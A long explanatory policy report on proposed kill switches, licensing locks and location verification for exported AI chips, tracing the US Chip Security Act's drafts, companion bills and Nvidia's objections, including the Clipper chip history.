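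Nvidia has restricted a product this way before. In 2021 it limited how fast the GeForce RTX 3060, a consumer graphics card, could mine cryptocurrency, and used signature checks to stop owners from removing the limit. Nvidia then released a developer driver that accidentally removed the limit in some configurations, as AnandTech's *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle* recounts. The signature checks did not prevent this because the driver came from Nvidia. Petrie warns of the same problem with AI chips, since anyone whose chip can still run a flawed signed version of the firmware can exploit the flaw indefinitely.

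The main argument against calling this power a kill switch is that the owner has to install the update. A smuggler could decline it and keep running the old firmware, since rollback protection blocks old versions only after somebody raises the minimum version. Petrie therefore suggests that governments require owners to update, or that updating become a condition of keeping a warranty or of easier approval for future purchases. Nvidia could load the new firmware on future chips at the factory, but it would have almost no way to update chips already in China.

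So Nvidia could create a kill switch, but that doesn't mean its chips already have one. This difference is more reassuring to owners who can do without updates than to those who need Nvidia's security fixes and newest features. Owners who need the updates have to trust every future release, as buyers of any device with signed firmware do.

Owners also have little ability to check what they install, because much of the code and hardware documentation is secret. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* describes reading the control registers of an H100, the small stores of data that govern its settings, with confidential-computing mode switched on. The protections hid nearly all of them, but 1,042 fields still returned values, and there was no public documentation of what each one did. The researchers asked Nvidia to explain them. The test concerned data protection and is not evidence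 of a hidden shut-off, but such secrecy makes it hard for any outsider, including the Chinese regulator that raised the issue over the H20, to confirm that there isn't one.

### Where the proposals came from

The US government invited some of this work when it tightened its chip controls in October 2023. BIS asked for technical proposals for limiting the training of large AI models, and suggested that it could exempt chips with such limits from the rules.

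Two think tanks published detailed proposals in January 2024. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* proposed a hardened security module on every high-performance data-centre AI chip that would stop the chip from working without up-to-date firmware and, where the rules required one, a current licence. CNAS estimated that leading firms would need between 18 months and four years to make this secure enough. A working paper by Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at the RAND Corporation introduced the term "hardware-enabled mechanisms", which later authors adopted. It covered offline licensing and a "fixed set" design, which would leave individual chips usable but limit how many could work together at high speed, so that a buyer could not assemble them into a large training cluster.

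In April 2024, Petrie proposed a firmware design that was a quicker, weaker version of the same idea. In July, the Senate Appropriations Committee approved a bill that directed the Commerce Department to report on whether on-chip mechanisms could help enforce export controls.

By December 2024, CNAS was recommending location verification for immediate use and more research on the rest. It still saw promise in offline licensing, but said that licensing did not imply "an at-will remote shutdown capability" and that its authors did not advocate one. Unlike at-will shutdown, licensing lets a chip's owner know in advance how much work the chip can do. But whoever issues the licence can still shut the chip down later by declining to renew the licence when it runs out.

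Many of these proposals presented the mechanisms as a way to sell more chips. CNAS wanted the Commerce Department to promise chipmakers access to export markets if they built the security features, and Petrie thought Nvidia might accept a lock that let it sell to customers it could not otherwise supply. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* takes the same approach, but would phase in the requirements because some mechanisms could need years of research. In March 2025, *Superintelligence Strategy* recommended geofencing and periodic authorisation alongside export controls, on the grounds that even imperfect measures would reduce the number of working smuggled chips.

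Bill Foster brought the idea to Congress two months later. His planned bill combined a boot lock with tracking and would have given the Commerce Department six months to write the rules, according to Reuters. He said it was time to begin detailed discussions with chipmakers about how to implement both. The other lawmakers Reuters quoted, Raja Krishnamoorthi and John Moolenaar, supported location checks but did not mention the lock.

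The Chip Security Act includes location tracking but not remote disabling. CAIS Action Fund points out that, under the act's text, it may not be interpreted as requiring a kill switch or geofencing.

Later research on locks focused more on dangerous AI systems and international agreements than on smuggling. ARIA, a British government research agency, commissioned a set of papers on "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", or flexHEG. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a sealed enclosure that holds the AI chip and a second processor that can enforce rules on it. If someone tampers with the enclosure, the system erases the chip's secret keys. Designers could also have it blow enough fuses to disable the chip permanently, but a false alarm would then destroy an honest owner's chip. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne,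 2025) sets out ways to add such controls, from software changes to retrofitted and fully integrated hardware.

Petrie's 2025 design replaces the single controlling processor with thousands of small "security blocks". Each block would check for a licence and perform some essential task, such as adding numbers or routing data, so an attacker would have to defeat most of them without breaking the chip. A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use at most 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. The blocks would contain only the public key for checking licences, so an attacker would have no secret keys to extract.

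Other researchers have looked at slowing chips down instead of stopping them. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) evaluated ten ways to restrict a GPU's memory system while it runs and found four that caused large drops in performance. Three involve the size, delay and bandwidth of a cache, which holds data close to the processor, and the fourth limits how often the processor can reach its shared memory. If an honest owner's chip were restricted by mistake, throttling might do less harm than disabling it, but something still has to trigger the throttling.

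These designs are years from use. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) classes on-chip metering, which an expiring licence depends on, as still requiring research and development, and cites earlier work that found no functional prototypes. Ansari also cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years, and that the chips would take another four years to spread widely. If work began now, they would be widespread in 2032 at the earliest. A firmware lock could be ready sooner, but would give less protection against someone with physical access to the chip.

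Known data centres could be shut down by cruder means. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that an operator could unplug the building and that outsiders could confirm this from its power use. This might suit two governments that had agreed to a pause, but it would not disable a smuggled chip in an unknown location.

### How the risks compare with those of a location check

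A location check and a geofence differ most in the harm a false alarm can do. A location check can tolerate many slow replies from lawful chips, because each one only gives an investigator a reason to ask questions. If a slow reply triggered a geofence, a lawful data centre could lose its computing power because of a badly routed cable, before anyone had looked into the cause.

Stolen keys would do different kinds of damage too:

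- With a chip's identity key, a thief could have another machine answer a location check in its place, which would hide that one chip.
- With the key that signs licences, a thief could issue unlimited licences and defeat the lock, but could not use the key to stop anybody's chip.
- With the key to a direct command, a thief could stop every chip within reach.

NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argues that kill switches create single points of failure. This is most obviously true of the direct command, but it also applies to licensing, where an attacker would have to block the licensing service or destroy its keys. If every copy of the signing key were destroyed, all the chips that depended on it would eventually stop working permanently. Petrie proposes keeping backups in several places, using separate keys for different batches of chips, and requiring several organisations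 to sign together. If all of them had to sign, any one could block renewals, so a threshold such as two-thirds would be safer for owners. If a location service failed in the same way, the checker would be left without information, but the chips would keep working.

A lock also needs much better physical security, because it must withstand tampering by the person who has the chip. Nertney and Mandakolathur list sophisticated physical attacks as outside the scope of Nvidia's confidential computing. An owner who extracted a chip's key could also defeat location checks, but those checks need only a genuine signature from the chip. A lock also needs an accurate meter and a halting mechanism that the owner cannot disconnect.

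Several objections to a kill switch also apply to location checks. Both would probably add code to sensitive firmware, where a bug could let attackers in. Both also depend on somebody guarding signing keys, and with either, foreign buyers would have to trust software they cannot fully inspect.

A ping-based location check could not alter a chip's performance, as CAIS Action Fund argues, so it does not raise the fear of a sudden shutdown in the same way. But that does not rule out a later update that could. In its December 2024 paper, CNAS suggested easier export approval for chips with secure location verification, then said that the government could later extend the scheme to offline licensing and limits on linking chips together. Foreign buyers who see location checks as a first step towards a lock can therefore point to a published proposal. But a lock would need new firmware or hardware,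 and a government or chipmaker would have to decide separately to use it.

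## What the Chip Security Act would require

The Chip Security Act would order the US Commerce Department to require a way of detecting whether exported AI chips have gone to China or other restricted countries. The original bill, introduced in May 2025, would have required location verification for every covered chip within 180 days. The version its sponsors were promoting a year later would also accept inspections, give Commerce up to a year, and leave most of the important choices to the department.

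Congress had not passed any version of the Chip Security Act by 7 December 2026. The most detailed recent text is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican and the act's lead House sponsor, offered it in June as an addition to the annual defence bill. Negotiators may have changed the wording since then.

### How the wording changed

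Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced the U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025) on 8 May 2025. His bill would have required location verification on covered chips before they were exported or transferred abroad, with a 180-day deadline. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) followed a week later with the same requirement and deadline. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*, only the Senate version gave the Defense Department a part in studying further mechanisms.

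Cotton's bill defined a "chip security mechanism" as almost any software, firmware, hardware or physical security measure, and gave no examples. Because the mechanism also had to verify location, it was unclear whether an occasional visit to a data centre would qualify. A House draft from July 2025 settled this by listing on-site audits, company certifications and ping-based checks as acceptable methods. In August, Huizenga tried and failed to add the measure to the previous year's defence bill, through an amendment that gave Commerce a year instead of 180 days. His later versions kept the list and the longer deadline.

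| | May 2025 bills | House committee version, March 2026 | Defence bill amendment, June 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chips covered | Advanced chips and computers in four export categories, plus close equivalents | Advanced AI chips sent abroad | Advanced chips and computers for data centres, excluding CPUs and network switches |
| Purpose of the mechanism | To verify location | To verify whether a chip has gone illegally to a "destination of concern" | The same, as far as this fits Commerce's own recommendations |
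| Permitted methods | Any that verify location | About four, including on-site audits and ping-based checks | On-site audits or inventories, company attestations, ping-based checks, and others that Commerce finds convincing |
| Deadlines | 180 days | One year | 210 days for a report, 270 for draft rules, one year for final rules |
| Reporting duties | Licence holders must report credible information about a wrong location, a wrong user or tampering | The rules must include a duty to report when a mechanism cannot confirm that a chip has not been diverted | The rules may include that duty |
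| Later studies | Due after one year; Commerce must then require any further mechanism it finds appropriate | Due after two years; Commerce may then require improvements | Due after two years, then annually for three; Commerce may then require improvements |

The bills identify chips by the codes Commerce uses to classify exports. Code 3A090 covers the most capable AI chips, and 4A090 covers computers that contain them. Codes ending in ".z" cover equally powerful products that Commerce lists elsewhere, for example because they include encryption. The June amendment leaves out anything its maker did not design or market for data centres, so a fast gaming card would be exempt. Commerce also would not have to apply the rules to chips inside the United States, or to companies such as Taiwan's TSMC that manufacture chips but do not design them.

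Later versions also define diversion more narrowly. Cotton's bill would have required a licence holder to report a chip that was anywhere other than the location on the licence application. A chip moved from Riyadh to Kuala Lumpur without permission would have counted. The March and June versions cover only "destinations of concern", which the June text defines as countries under a US arms embargo (including China) and any others that Commerce adds. Malaysia is not on the embargo list, so the same move would not count unless Commerce added Malaysia.

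Later versions of the bill would require less evidence for a report than Cotton's, which required "credible information" that something had gone wrong. Under the later versions, a mechanism's failure to confirm that a chip was outside restricted countries could lead to a report. It would be enough for a chip to stop responding, once the people responsible had been given reasonable time to check or repair the equipment. Lawful chips will often respond slowly or not at all, so the number of reports will depend heavily on how long Commerce makes that grace period.

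Two small wording changes between March and June gave Commerce more freedom. The March text, which Rehman quotes, called for final rules that "include" a reporting requirement, while the June text has "may include". Mechanisms had to verify diversion "to the maximum extent practicable" in the March text, but this became "to the extent consistent with the recommendations" in Commerce's own report to Congress. If Commerce recommended only a yearly audit, it could apparently satisfy the Act by requiring only that.

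### What Commerce would have to do, and by when

If the president signed the June text on 31 December 2026, Commerce would have to begin an assessment the same day. It would look for mechanisms that work, estimate their costs and consult chip companies, security and privacy experts, and researchers. It would have to tell Congress by 29 July 2027 which mechanisms it planned to propose. Draft rules would be due by 27 September and final rules by the end of the year. That would leave Commerce 95 days to collect comments on the draft, revise it and publish the final rules.

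Commerce could set different requirements for different regions and companies. It might, for instance, demand ping-based checks from a new cloud company in South-East Asia but accept a periodic statement from an American company that runs its own data centre in Ireland. The June text calls such a statement an "attestation", but it is unrelated to the cryptographic attestation that a chip produces.

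A company attestation confirms that every chip is accounted for. The company must have its headquarters in the United States, be a subsidiary of one that does, or convince Commerce that it is reliable. Commerce must also find that the American company keeps continuous and secure control of the chips, including their operation, repair and disposal. The July 2025 draft mentioned only control and operation. Adding repair and disposal makes sense, because a smuggler could otherwise report working chips as broken and sell them.

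This option would suit the big American cloud companies, which already own and run their hardware overseas. Megaspeed, the Singapore company under investigation over missing chips, would have needed the Commerce Department to vouch for it.

The draft rules would have to explain how companies can comply in countries that restrict the transfer of data abroad. Commerce could also keep a register of exported chips, with their locations and current users, and demand the information needed to maintain it. Cotton's bill would let Commerce demand this information only from holders of a licence or other authorisation. The June text would extend that power to cover anyone involved in designing, making, selling, guarding, distributing or exporting the chips.

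Supporters of the Act have offered chip companies the prospect of looser export controls in return. Cotton's bill lists "increased flexibility in export controls" among its aims, with larger and faster shipments to partner countries. Under the June text, Commerce's report to Congress must include any recommendations it has for relaxing controls on chips that include the mechanisms. But neither version requires Commerce to recommend or make such changes, so a company that paid to comply would have no guarantee of a new market.

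Commerce could waive the requirements only if it determined, after consulting the State, Defense and Energy departments, that the mechanisms unduly burdened American competitiveness and conflicted with national security. It would also have to determine that its other export-control powers had not solved the problems caused by foreign chips that are free of the same rules. It would then have to give Congress at least 30 days' notice and a detailed quantitative analysis. If Commerce disliked the Act, it could more easily write lenient rules than meet these conditions.

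The amendment would also require the Defense Department to report within 180 days, and every year after that, on how the Chinese military's Rocket Force uses AI. That force runs China's land-based missiles.

### Following one chip through the scheme

Suppose the June text has become law and an American company wants to export a server to a cloud company in Riyadh. Commerce has chosen ping-based checks for this buyer and included a duty to report.

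1. The exporter applies for a licence, naming the buyer and the data centre, and Commerce approves. The chip security requirement would also cover an export that needed no licence.
2. The exporter makes sure that the chip's software or firmware supports the check. The Act does not direct Commerce to require location features that need physical changes to the hardware.
3. The chip goes into service and answers a landmark server in Riyadh in 2 milliseconds. At the speed of light in fibre, this puts it within 200 km of the landmark, so it is still in Saudi Arabia.
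4. The buyer secretly unplugs the server and ships it to Shenzhen. The chip has no power on the journey, so it stops answering.
5. The grace period begins. The buyer might say that the server is under repair, and the checker would ask for evidence.
6. When the period ends without an explanation, the responsible company tells BIS that it cannot confirm that the chip is outside a destination of concern.
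7. BIS asks for sales records, inspects the data centre and finds the server missing. It can now treat the case as a violation of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, under which a wilful offender can face up to 20 years in prison.

The chip would still work in Shenzhen. If its new owner let it reply to the landmark, the reply would take at least about 68 milliseconds, too long to show that the chip was in a permitted location. The owner would more likely block the check altogether. Either way, BIS would learn which buyer had lost which chip, probably within weeks or months, and could refuse that buyer more chips.

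It is not yet clear whether Nvidia, the server company or the buyer in Riyadh would have to make the report in step 6. Under the June text, Commerce would have to seek public comments on which "categories of persons" the duty should cover. A dishonest buyer has a reason not to report, so the scheme would work much better if the results went directly to someone else.

If Commerce chose audits instead, a buyer could ship a server to Shenzhen the day after an annual audit had correctly counted every chip, and the move might go unnoticed for almost a year. The June text sets no minimum frequency for audits.

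### Kill switches and later studies

The June text includes a rule that nothing in it "may be construed to direct the Secretary" of Commerce to require a mechanism that could hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". The same rule covers mechanisms that would meaningfully undermine a chip's cybersecurity.

Cotton's original bill contains no such rule. It also directs Commerce to study "methods to modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips, which could include disabling or slowing them. If Commerce then found a mechanism appropriate, it would have to require that mechanism on exported chips within two years. This first Senate version could therefore have led to a mandatory kill switch about three years after enactment without another vote in Congress, though the bill itself did not require one.

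Cotton's bill also asks for a study of "workload verification", which means checking what kind of computing a chip is doing. This would be far more intrusive than finding out which country the chip is in. Dataquest's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*, an article from March 2026, objected that the latest version still raised the possibility, and argued that even a hint of such reporting would worry friendly governments and their companies.

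The June text mentions neither workload verification nor ways to change what a diverted chip can do. Commerce would still study how to prevent tampering, along with "any other method" it thought appropriate for preventing unauthorised use, a phrase broad enough to let it examine shut-off functions, though the text no longer requires it to. Based on the results, Commerce "may" require improved mechanisms, whereas Cotton's bill used "shall". It would have to prioritise reducing confidentiality and cybersecurity risks.

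The rule in the June text prevents anybody from reading the Act as an order to require a kill switch. It doesn't prohibit Commerce from requiring one under its broad existing powers over exports, which the amendment leaves in place. CAIS Action Fund's claim that the Act "explicitly forbids" backdoors, kill switches and spyware therefore overstates the rule, at least as it stands in the June text. A chipmaker could cite the rule in court as evidence of what Congress intended, and that would probably carry some weight. But a foreign buyer who wanted a guarantee would need a flat prohibition, which the June text does not contain.

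The Foundation for American Innovation makes the narrower claim that the Act doesn't call for GPS tracking, geofencing or kill switches. That is true of both Cotton's bill and the June amendment, but the claim omits the study of functionality in Cotton's bill.

### The criticism that the Act is too weak

Most objections to the Act come from industry and concern security, cost and foreign trust. Rehman, who says she has no legal experience, instead reads the March 2026 version as too weak, with inspections that are too easy to evade and deadlines that are too long.

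The bill calls for "periodic" audits, which need not be random or unannounced. Rehman compares them with nuclear inspections, where inspectors visit at short notice so that nobody has time to move incriminating material. Prosecutors in the Supermicro case allege that the defendants showed inspectors dummy servers. An owner who knows the date of a visit can also borrow chips from another site to hide a shortfall.

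The wording would still allow Commerce to require surprise inspections in its rules. Commerce could probably also accept Avellar and Grunewald's proposal that owners bring randomly chosen chips to an embassy at short notice, since the June text allows other methods that show "with significant confidence" that a chip has not gone to a restricted country. But Commerce could instead accept a visit that the owner had known about for months.

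Rehman's fear that AI will advance too quickly for the bill's deadlines is only partly convincing. Commerce would have a year to impose the basic requirement, double the original 180 days, and two years to study improvements. It could then take another two years to require them, so better mechanisms might not be compulsory until four years after enactment. Rehman acknowledges that these deadlines are upper limits and wants Commerce to move much faster.

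For the basic requirement, though, the engineering may need close to a year. Estimates for introducing ping-based checks range from about six months to a year, so the 180-day deadline would have left almost no room for testing or public comment. Audits need no new technology, so Commerce could reasonably start them earlier and add ping-based checks later, which the June text does not prevent.

Her third point, about the chip register, may matter most in practice. Commerce "may" keep a record of where exported chips are and who uses them, but it does not have to. A checker can test whether a chip is outside China without knowing its approved address, but to notice that a chip has stopped responding, the checker has to know that the chip exists and should be responding. Without a complete list, the checker would most easily miss the unresponsive chips, which are the most likely to have been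 smuggled.

The June amendment, which Rehman does not discuss, further weakens the Act by leaving the reporting duty to Commerce. The Act also does little about chips already abroad. The requirement applies when somebody exports a chip, re-exports it from one foreign country to another, or transfers it to a new user within a country. A chip that a Malaysian data centre installed in 2025 would stay outside the scheme while it remained there with the same owner. If the owner then smuggled it to China, there might be no mechanism to reveal the move.

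The act also largely leaves out remote use. In its first assessment, Commerce would look for ways to tell whether someone had illegally "diverted or accessed" a chip, but the requirement that follows covers only diversion.

### Supporters and the bill's course through Congress

The Act has had support from both parties since the beginning. Four Republicans and four Democrats introduced the House version on 15 May 2025, according to Reuters' *US lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). Bill Foster, who had wanted a lock to stop unlicensed chips from starting up, became the lead Democrat on the bill, which did not require one, according to FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that endorses it.

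In July 2025, the White House's AI Action Plan recommended that Commerce and other agencies work with industry to explore using new and existing location verification features to ensure that advanced chips were not in countries of concern. This was well short of endorsing a mandate, but when the House Foreign Affairs Committee took up the bill on 26 March 2026, both Huizenga and John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House's select committee on China, presented the bill as a way to carry out the president's plan. Huizenga said in the Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026) that the bill had benefited from the administration's technical assistance and from industry feedback.

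The committee approved the bill 42 to 0, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*. By then the bill had longer deadlines and a choice of methods, which probably made a unanimous vote easier to get. Rehman assumes that pressure from the Semiconductor Industry Association lengthened the deadlines. Huizenga's remark about industry feedback is consistent with this but doesn't prove it.

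Companies that track shipments also wrote in support of the Act in June 2026, NBC News reported. They have relevant experience, but some may also hope to sell their services to exporters that would have to comply. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, supports the Act too. Its president, Brad Carson, said that the Act and two related bills would give the government the tools it needs to counter both legal and illegal acquisition of American technology (Rocco, in *Senate NDAA Takes Major Step to Strengthen AI Chip Export Controls*).

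Congress rarely has time to pass such a measure on its own, so the sponsors turned to the annual defence bill, the NDAA. In July 2026, senators put the Chip Security Act and two companion bills into the manager's amendment, a package of changes that a bill's leaders propose together. *Tech: Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a news story that Senator Jim Banks reposted, called this a big win for China hawks. It also reported that the tech industry strongly opposed all three bills and that the administration had not yet publicly stated its views on them.

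Senate Democrats then voted against opening debate on the defence bill because of the Iran war and the cost. The House passed its version, which authorised about $1.15 trillion, on 22 July (Ripon Advance, *LaHood’s priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA*, 2026). In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared the House bill with one that had passed only the Senate Armed Services Committee. Leaders of the two chambers therefore had to negotiate a final text.

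Tim Scott's position mattered because he chairs the Senate Banking Committee, where Cotton's bill had gone. Politico, as quoted by Political Wire, reported that he signalled support for the chip bills for the first time on 3 December. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), which cites Bloomberg for part of the story, describes Scott as the last lawmaker whose approval the measures needed. House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include them. Scott gave his approval shortly before the hearing at which Huang acknowledged smuggling.

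### The companion bills

The three bills cover different ways for China to obtain AI computing power:

- The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of chips as capable as Nvidia's Blackwell generation to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months, and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips.
- The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of the machines that make advanced chips, and give allied countries 150 days to adopt matching controls.
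- The Chip Security Act would help to find chips that reached China in spite of the controls.

The Overwatch ban was originally to last two years. Faisal reports that the bill also targets Chinese companies that use advanced chips remotely in foreign data centres, which would address a gap that location checks cannot close. FDD Action (2026) lists Republicans and Democrats among the bill's Senate sponsors, including Cotton and Jeanne Shaheen.

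The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170*, 2026) would mainly affect ASML of the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron of Japan. Negotiators softened it so that companies could still service restricted machines in China with US government permission.

An earlier measure, the GAIN AI Act, would have made chipmakers give American customers priority over buyers in China. The Senate passed it in October 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Passes AI Chip Export Limits on Nvidia, AMD to China* (2025). Nvidia then lobbied against it with White House backing, and negotiators removed it from that year's defence bill. Banks, who sponsored it, told Huang at the December hearing that Nvidia had spent $5 million lobbying against him.

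The Foundation for American Innovation also promotes the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would pay people who report smuggling 10% to 30% of the resulting fines. The act would complement location verification, because insiders could expose a front company that had passed every technical check. It isn't among the three bills that senators added to the defence bill.

Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat who backs all three, said at the hearing that "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged" to show which country it goes to. Her position is closer to the bills of May 2025 than to the June amendment, which would let a company comply through audits without tagging any chips.

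### What remained undecided in December 2026

On 4 December, Faisal reported that congressional leaders expected to release the defence bill within days. Three days later, IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026) reported that Banks was still urging the Senate to pass the chip measures without delay. He cited a survey for the Reagan National Defense Forum in which 57% of respondents supported strict limits on selling the most advanced AI chips to China and 36% opposed them. The question was about sales, so it reveals little about public opinion on tracking chips elsewhere.

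The drafts differ on several points that the final wording would settle, most importantly whether companies must report a chip they cannot account for. The final wording would also show whether negotiators kept the rule on kill switches.

President Trump's position was also uncertain. *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (The Washington Sun, December 2026) described members of Congress as still seeking his agreement. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, which makes it a good place to attach a contested measure. A president can still object, however. Trump vetoed the bill in December 2020 over unrelated provisions, and Congress overrode him. In 2025 the White House helped get the GAIN AI Act removed from the defence bill before the final vote, and it could have tried the same again.

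## Nvidia's case against mandated controls, and the replies

Nvidia made its fullest public argument against built-in controls in August 2025, days after Chinese regulators summoned the company over the H20. In a short post titled *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.*, its security chief, David Reber, denied that Nvidia's GPUs contain kill switches or backdoors and argued that they never should. His argument was addressed to the "pundits and policymakers" who, he said, were proposing to require such features.

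### How far the post is about location

Reber objects to hardware kill switches and other controls that would let somebody shut down a GPU remotely "without user knowledge and consent". A ping-based location check does not fit that description, because it cannot disable anything and the owner would know about it. Reber never discusses location checks, and he does not mention the Chip Security Act, export controls, smuggling or China.

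Reber comes closest to addressing location verification when he writes about phones. He says some people cite "find my phone" and "remote wipe" as models for a GPU kill switch, and he rejects the comparison because the phone's owner chooses and controls both features. But only remote wiping resembles a kill switch. Finding a phone is a location check, and Reber apparently doesn't object to one that the owner has chosen.

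Lawmakers were considering the kind of controls he opposed, though. Three months earlier, Bill Foster had told Reuters that he planned a bill to stop unlicensed chips from starting up. Tom Cotton's original Senate bill also called for a study of ways to change how diverted chips work. The June 2026 text of the Act requires neither, so the post's argument applies better to the May 2025 proposals than to the later text.

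Nvidia does not appear to have published a statement for or against the Act by name. Transformer reported in 2025 that the company had resisted endorsing the bill and had not responded to a request for comment. When Nvidia announced new compliance measures on 30 November 2026, it said it was confident Congress could set appropriate limits on the types and quantities of chips that may go to countries of concern, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026). That statement did not address what should happen to chips after they are sold. Most public opposition to the Act has come from trade associations and outside critics, who make several arguments that Reber does not.

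### Attackers and the Clipper chip

Reber's main security argument is that a control built into every chip is a single point of failure. Engineers normally protect a system with several layers of defense, so an attacker who gets through one still faces the others. Reber lists products containing Nvidia GPUs that an attacker might stop with a universal shut-off, including CT scanners, air-traffic radar, self-driving cars and casino machines.

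This is a good argument against a shut-off that works on command. But the list overstates the danger from the Act, because the June 2026 amendment excludes products that their makers did not design or market for data centres. Those would include game consoles, casino machines and probably most hospital scanners.

Reber also points to Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in many processors that could let one program read another's data. Researchers disclosed them in 2018, and he praises governments and companies for responding quickly and in unity. The episode also supports his case because manufacturers could not fully repair the hardware flaws in processors they had already sold, and some of the software workarounds slowed machines down. A mistake in a mandatory hardware control could be just as hard to fix.

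His main historical example is the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency designed to encrypt calls and data while leaving the government a way in. The Clinton administration announced it in 1993. In outline, it worked like this:

1. Each chip had its own secret key. Two government agencies each kept one part of a copy, an arrangement called key escrow.
2. For each conversation, the two devices agreed on a temporary key and used it to encrypt what they sent.
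3. The sending chip added a block of data called the Law Enforcement Access Field. This contained the temporary key, locked with the chip's own key, along with the chip's identity number and a 16-bit checksum.
4. The receiving chip tested the checksum and refused to decrypt anything if the test failed.
5. Investigators with legal authority could intercept the conversation, obtain both parts of the chip's key from the agencies and unlock the temporary key.

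In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, showed that users could defeat step 4. A 16-bit checksum has only 65,536 possible values, so a user could try random blocks until one passed. This took about 65,000 attempts on average, which a machine could usually complete in less than an hour. That was too slow for most phone calls but quick enough for email or stored files. The receiving chip would accept the false block, but investigators who opened it would find no usable key.

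Blaze had therefore found a way for users to shut the government out, but not a way for strangers to listen in. Luke O'Grady of the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, the most substantial outside critic of the Act, wrongly writes that the flaw allowed unauthorised access through the backdoor. Reber says, more vaguely, that malicious parties could tamper with the software. The fear of outsiders getting in was reasonable, but it mostly concerned the escrowed keys, which would have exposed users' conversations if stolen.

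The actual history of Clipper is better evidence that owners will cheat a mandated control than that hackers will exploit one. Someone trying to defeat Clipper had physical possession of the device, as much time as they needed and a motive, as does a smuggler with a rack of GPUs. The designers had also relied on a checksum that was too short, and nobody outside the government had been able to examine the full design before its release.

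CAIS Action Fund, which supports the Act, argues that a ping-based check would not be another Clipper because it would need no new hardware, could not read anyone's data, and would be run openly by companies instead of following a classified government design. The lack of access to data matters most. Someone who stole every Clipper key could have read private conversations. Stealing the keys used for location checks would let a thief fake the chips' locations, which would embarrass export officials but would not expose what the chips were computing.

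The claim about openness is weaker, because much of Nvidia's firmware is secret and outsiders could not fully inspect a location check that ran in it. CAIS Action Fund also says companies would tell the government only when they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. But the June text would let Commerce require a report whenever a company could not rule out diversion, and keep its own register of exported chips with their locations and users.

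That register deserves more attention from security critics than it has had. O'Grady worries that an adversary could exploit a flaw in the location mechanism to find chips in sensitive American and allied systems, because those customers buy the same models. A single ping reveals only a rough area, and Commerce would not have to apply the requirement to chips inside the United States. But the register would list advanced chips abroad and name each user, which would make it worth stealing. Commerce would have to guard it much as the escrow agencies had to guard their keys, although a thief would get only locations and customer names, not the means to read anything.

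O'Grady also says attackers might be able to use the mechanism to disrupt or disable chips. He bases this partly on the study of modified functionality in Cotton's bill and on earlier proposals for offline licensing, so the objection applies mainly to a lock that might be required later. His point about ageing equipment applies more widely. If Commerce updated its requirements every few years, older chips could keep the flaws of earlier versions, and security teams already struggle to manage products that manufacturers no longer support. A software check would be easier to repair than a hardware one, but only while Nvidia kept releasing updates for that model.

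Software experts told Reuters that location verification is possible without compromising a chip's security, The Decoder reported. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes a draft of the bill that would require Commerce to ensure that any mechanism did not introduce exploitable vulnerabilities. The analysis qualifies this with "in theory", which is fair because nobody can guarantee that new code has no flaws. The remaining risk of a location check is mostly the familiar one of adding code to sensitive equipment, plus the risk to the register. Neither is trivial, but both are far smaller than the risk Reber describes.

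### Software that the owner controls

Reber says Nvidia has always supported software for diagnostics, performance monitoring and updates, as long as customers know about it and consent. He argues that a hardwired kill switch would be different because it would be permanent and outside the owner's control. He compares it to buying a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake.

CAIS Action Fund uses Nvidia's own argument to defend location checks. Its version of a check would be transparent software that the chip's owner controls, and it quotes the company as saying that "software features, controlled by the user, are not hardware backdoors." The quotation leaves out the word "optional", which comes just before "software features" in Nvidia's post. The two sides disagree about that word, because a check required by law isn't optional even if it runs in software and the owner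 knows all about it.

Reber's contrast combines the difference between software and hardware, which affects how easily somebody can repair a mistake, with the difference between a feature the owner chooses and one somebody else imposes. These differences do not have to go together. A ping-based check under the Act would be imposed software, which Reber does not discuss. Foster's lock would also be imposed and could be in firmware, but it would stop the chip, and most of the parking-brake comparison depends on the chip being stopped.

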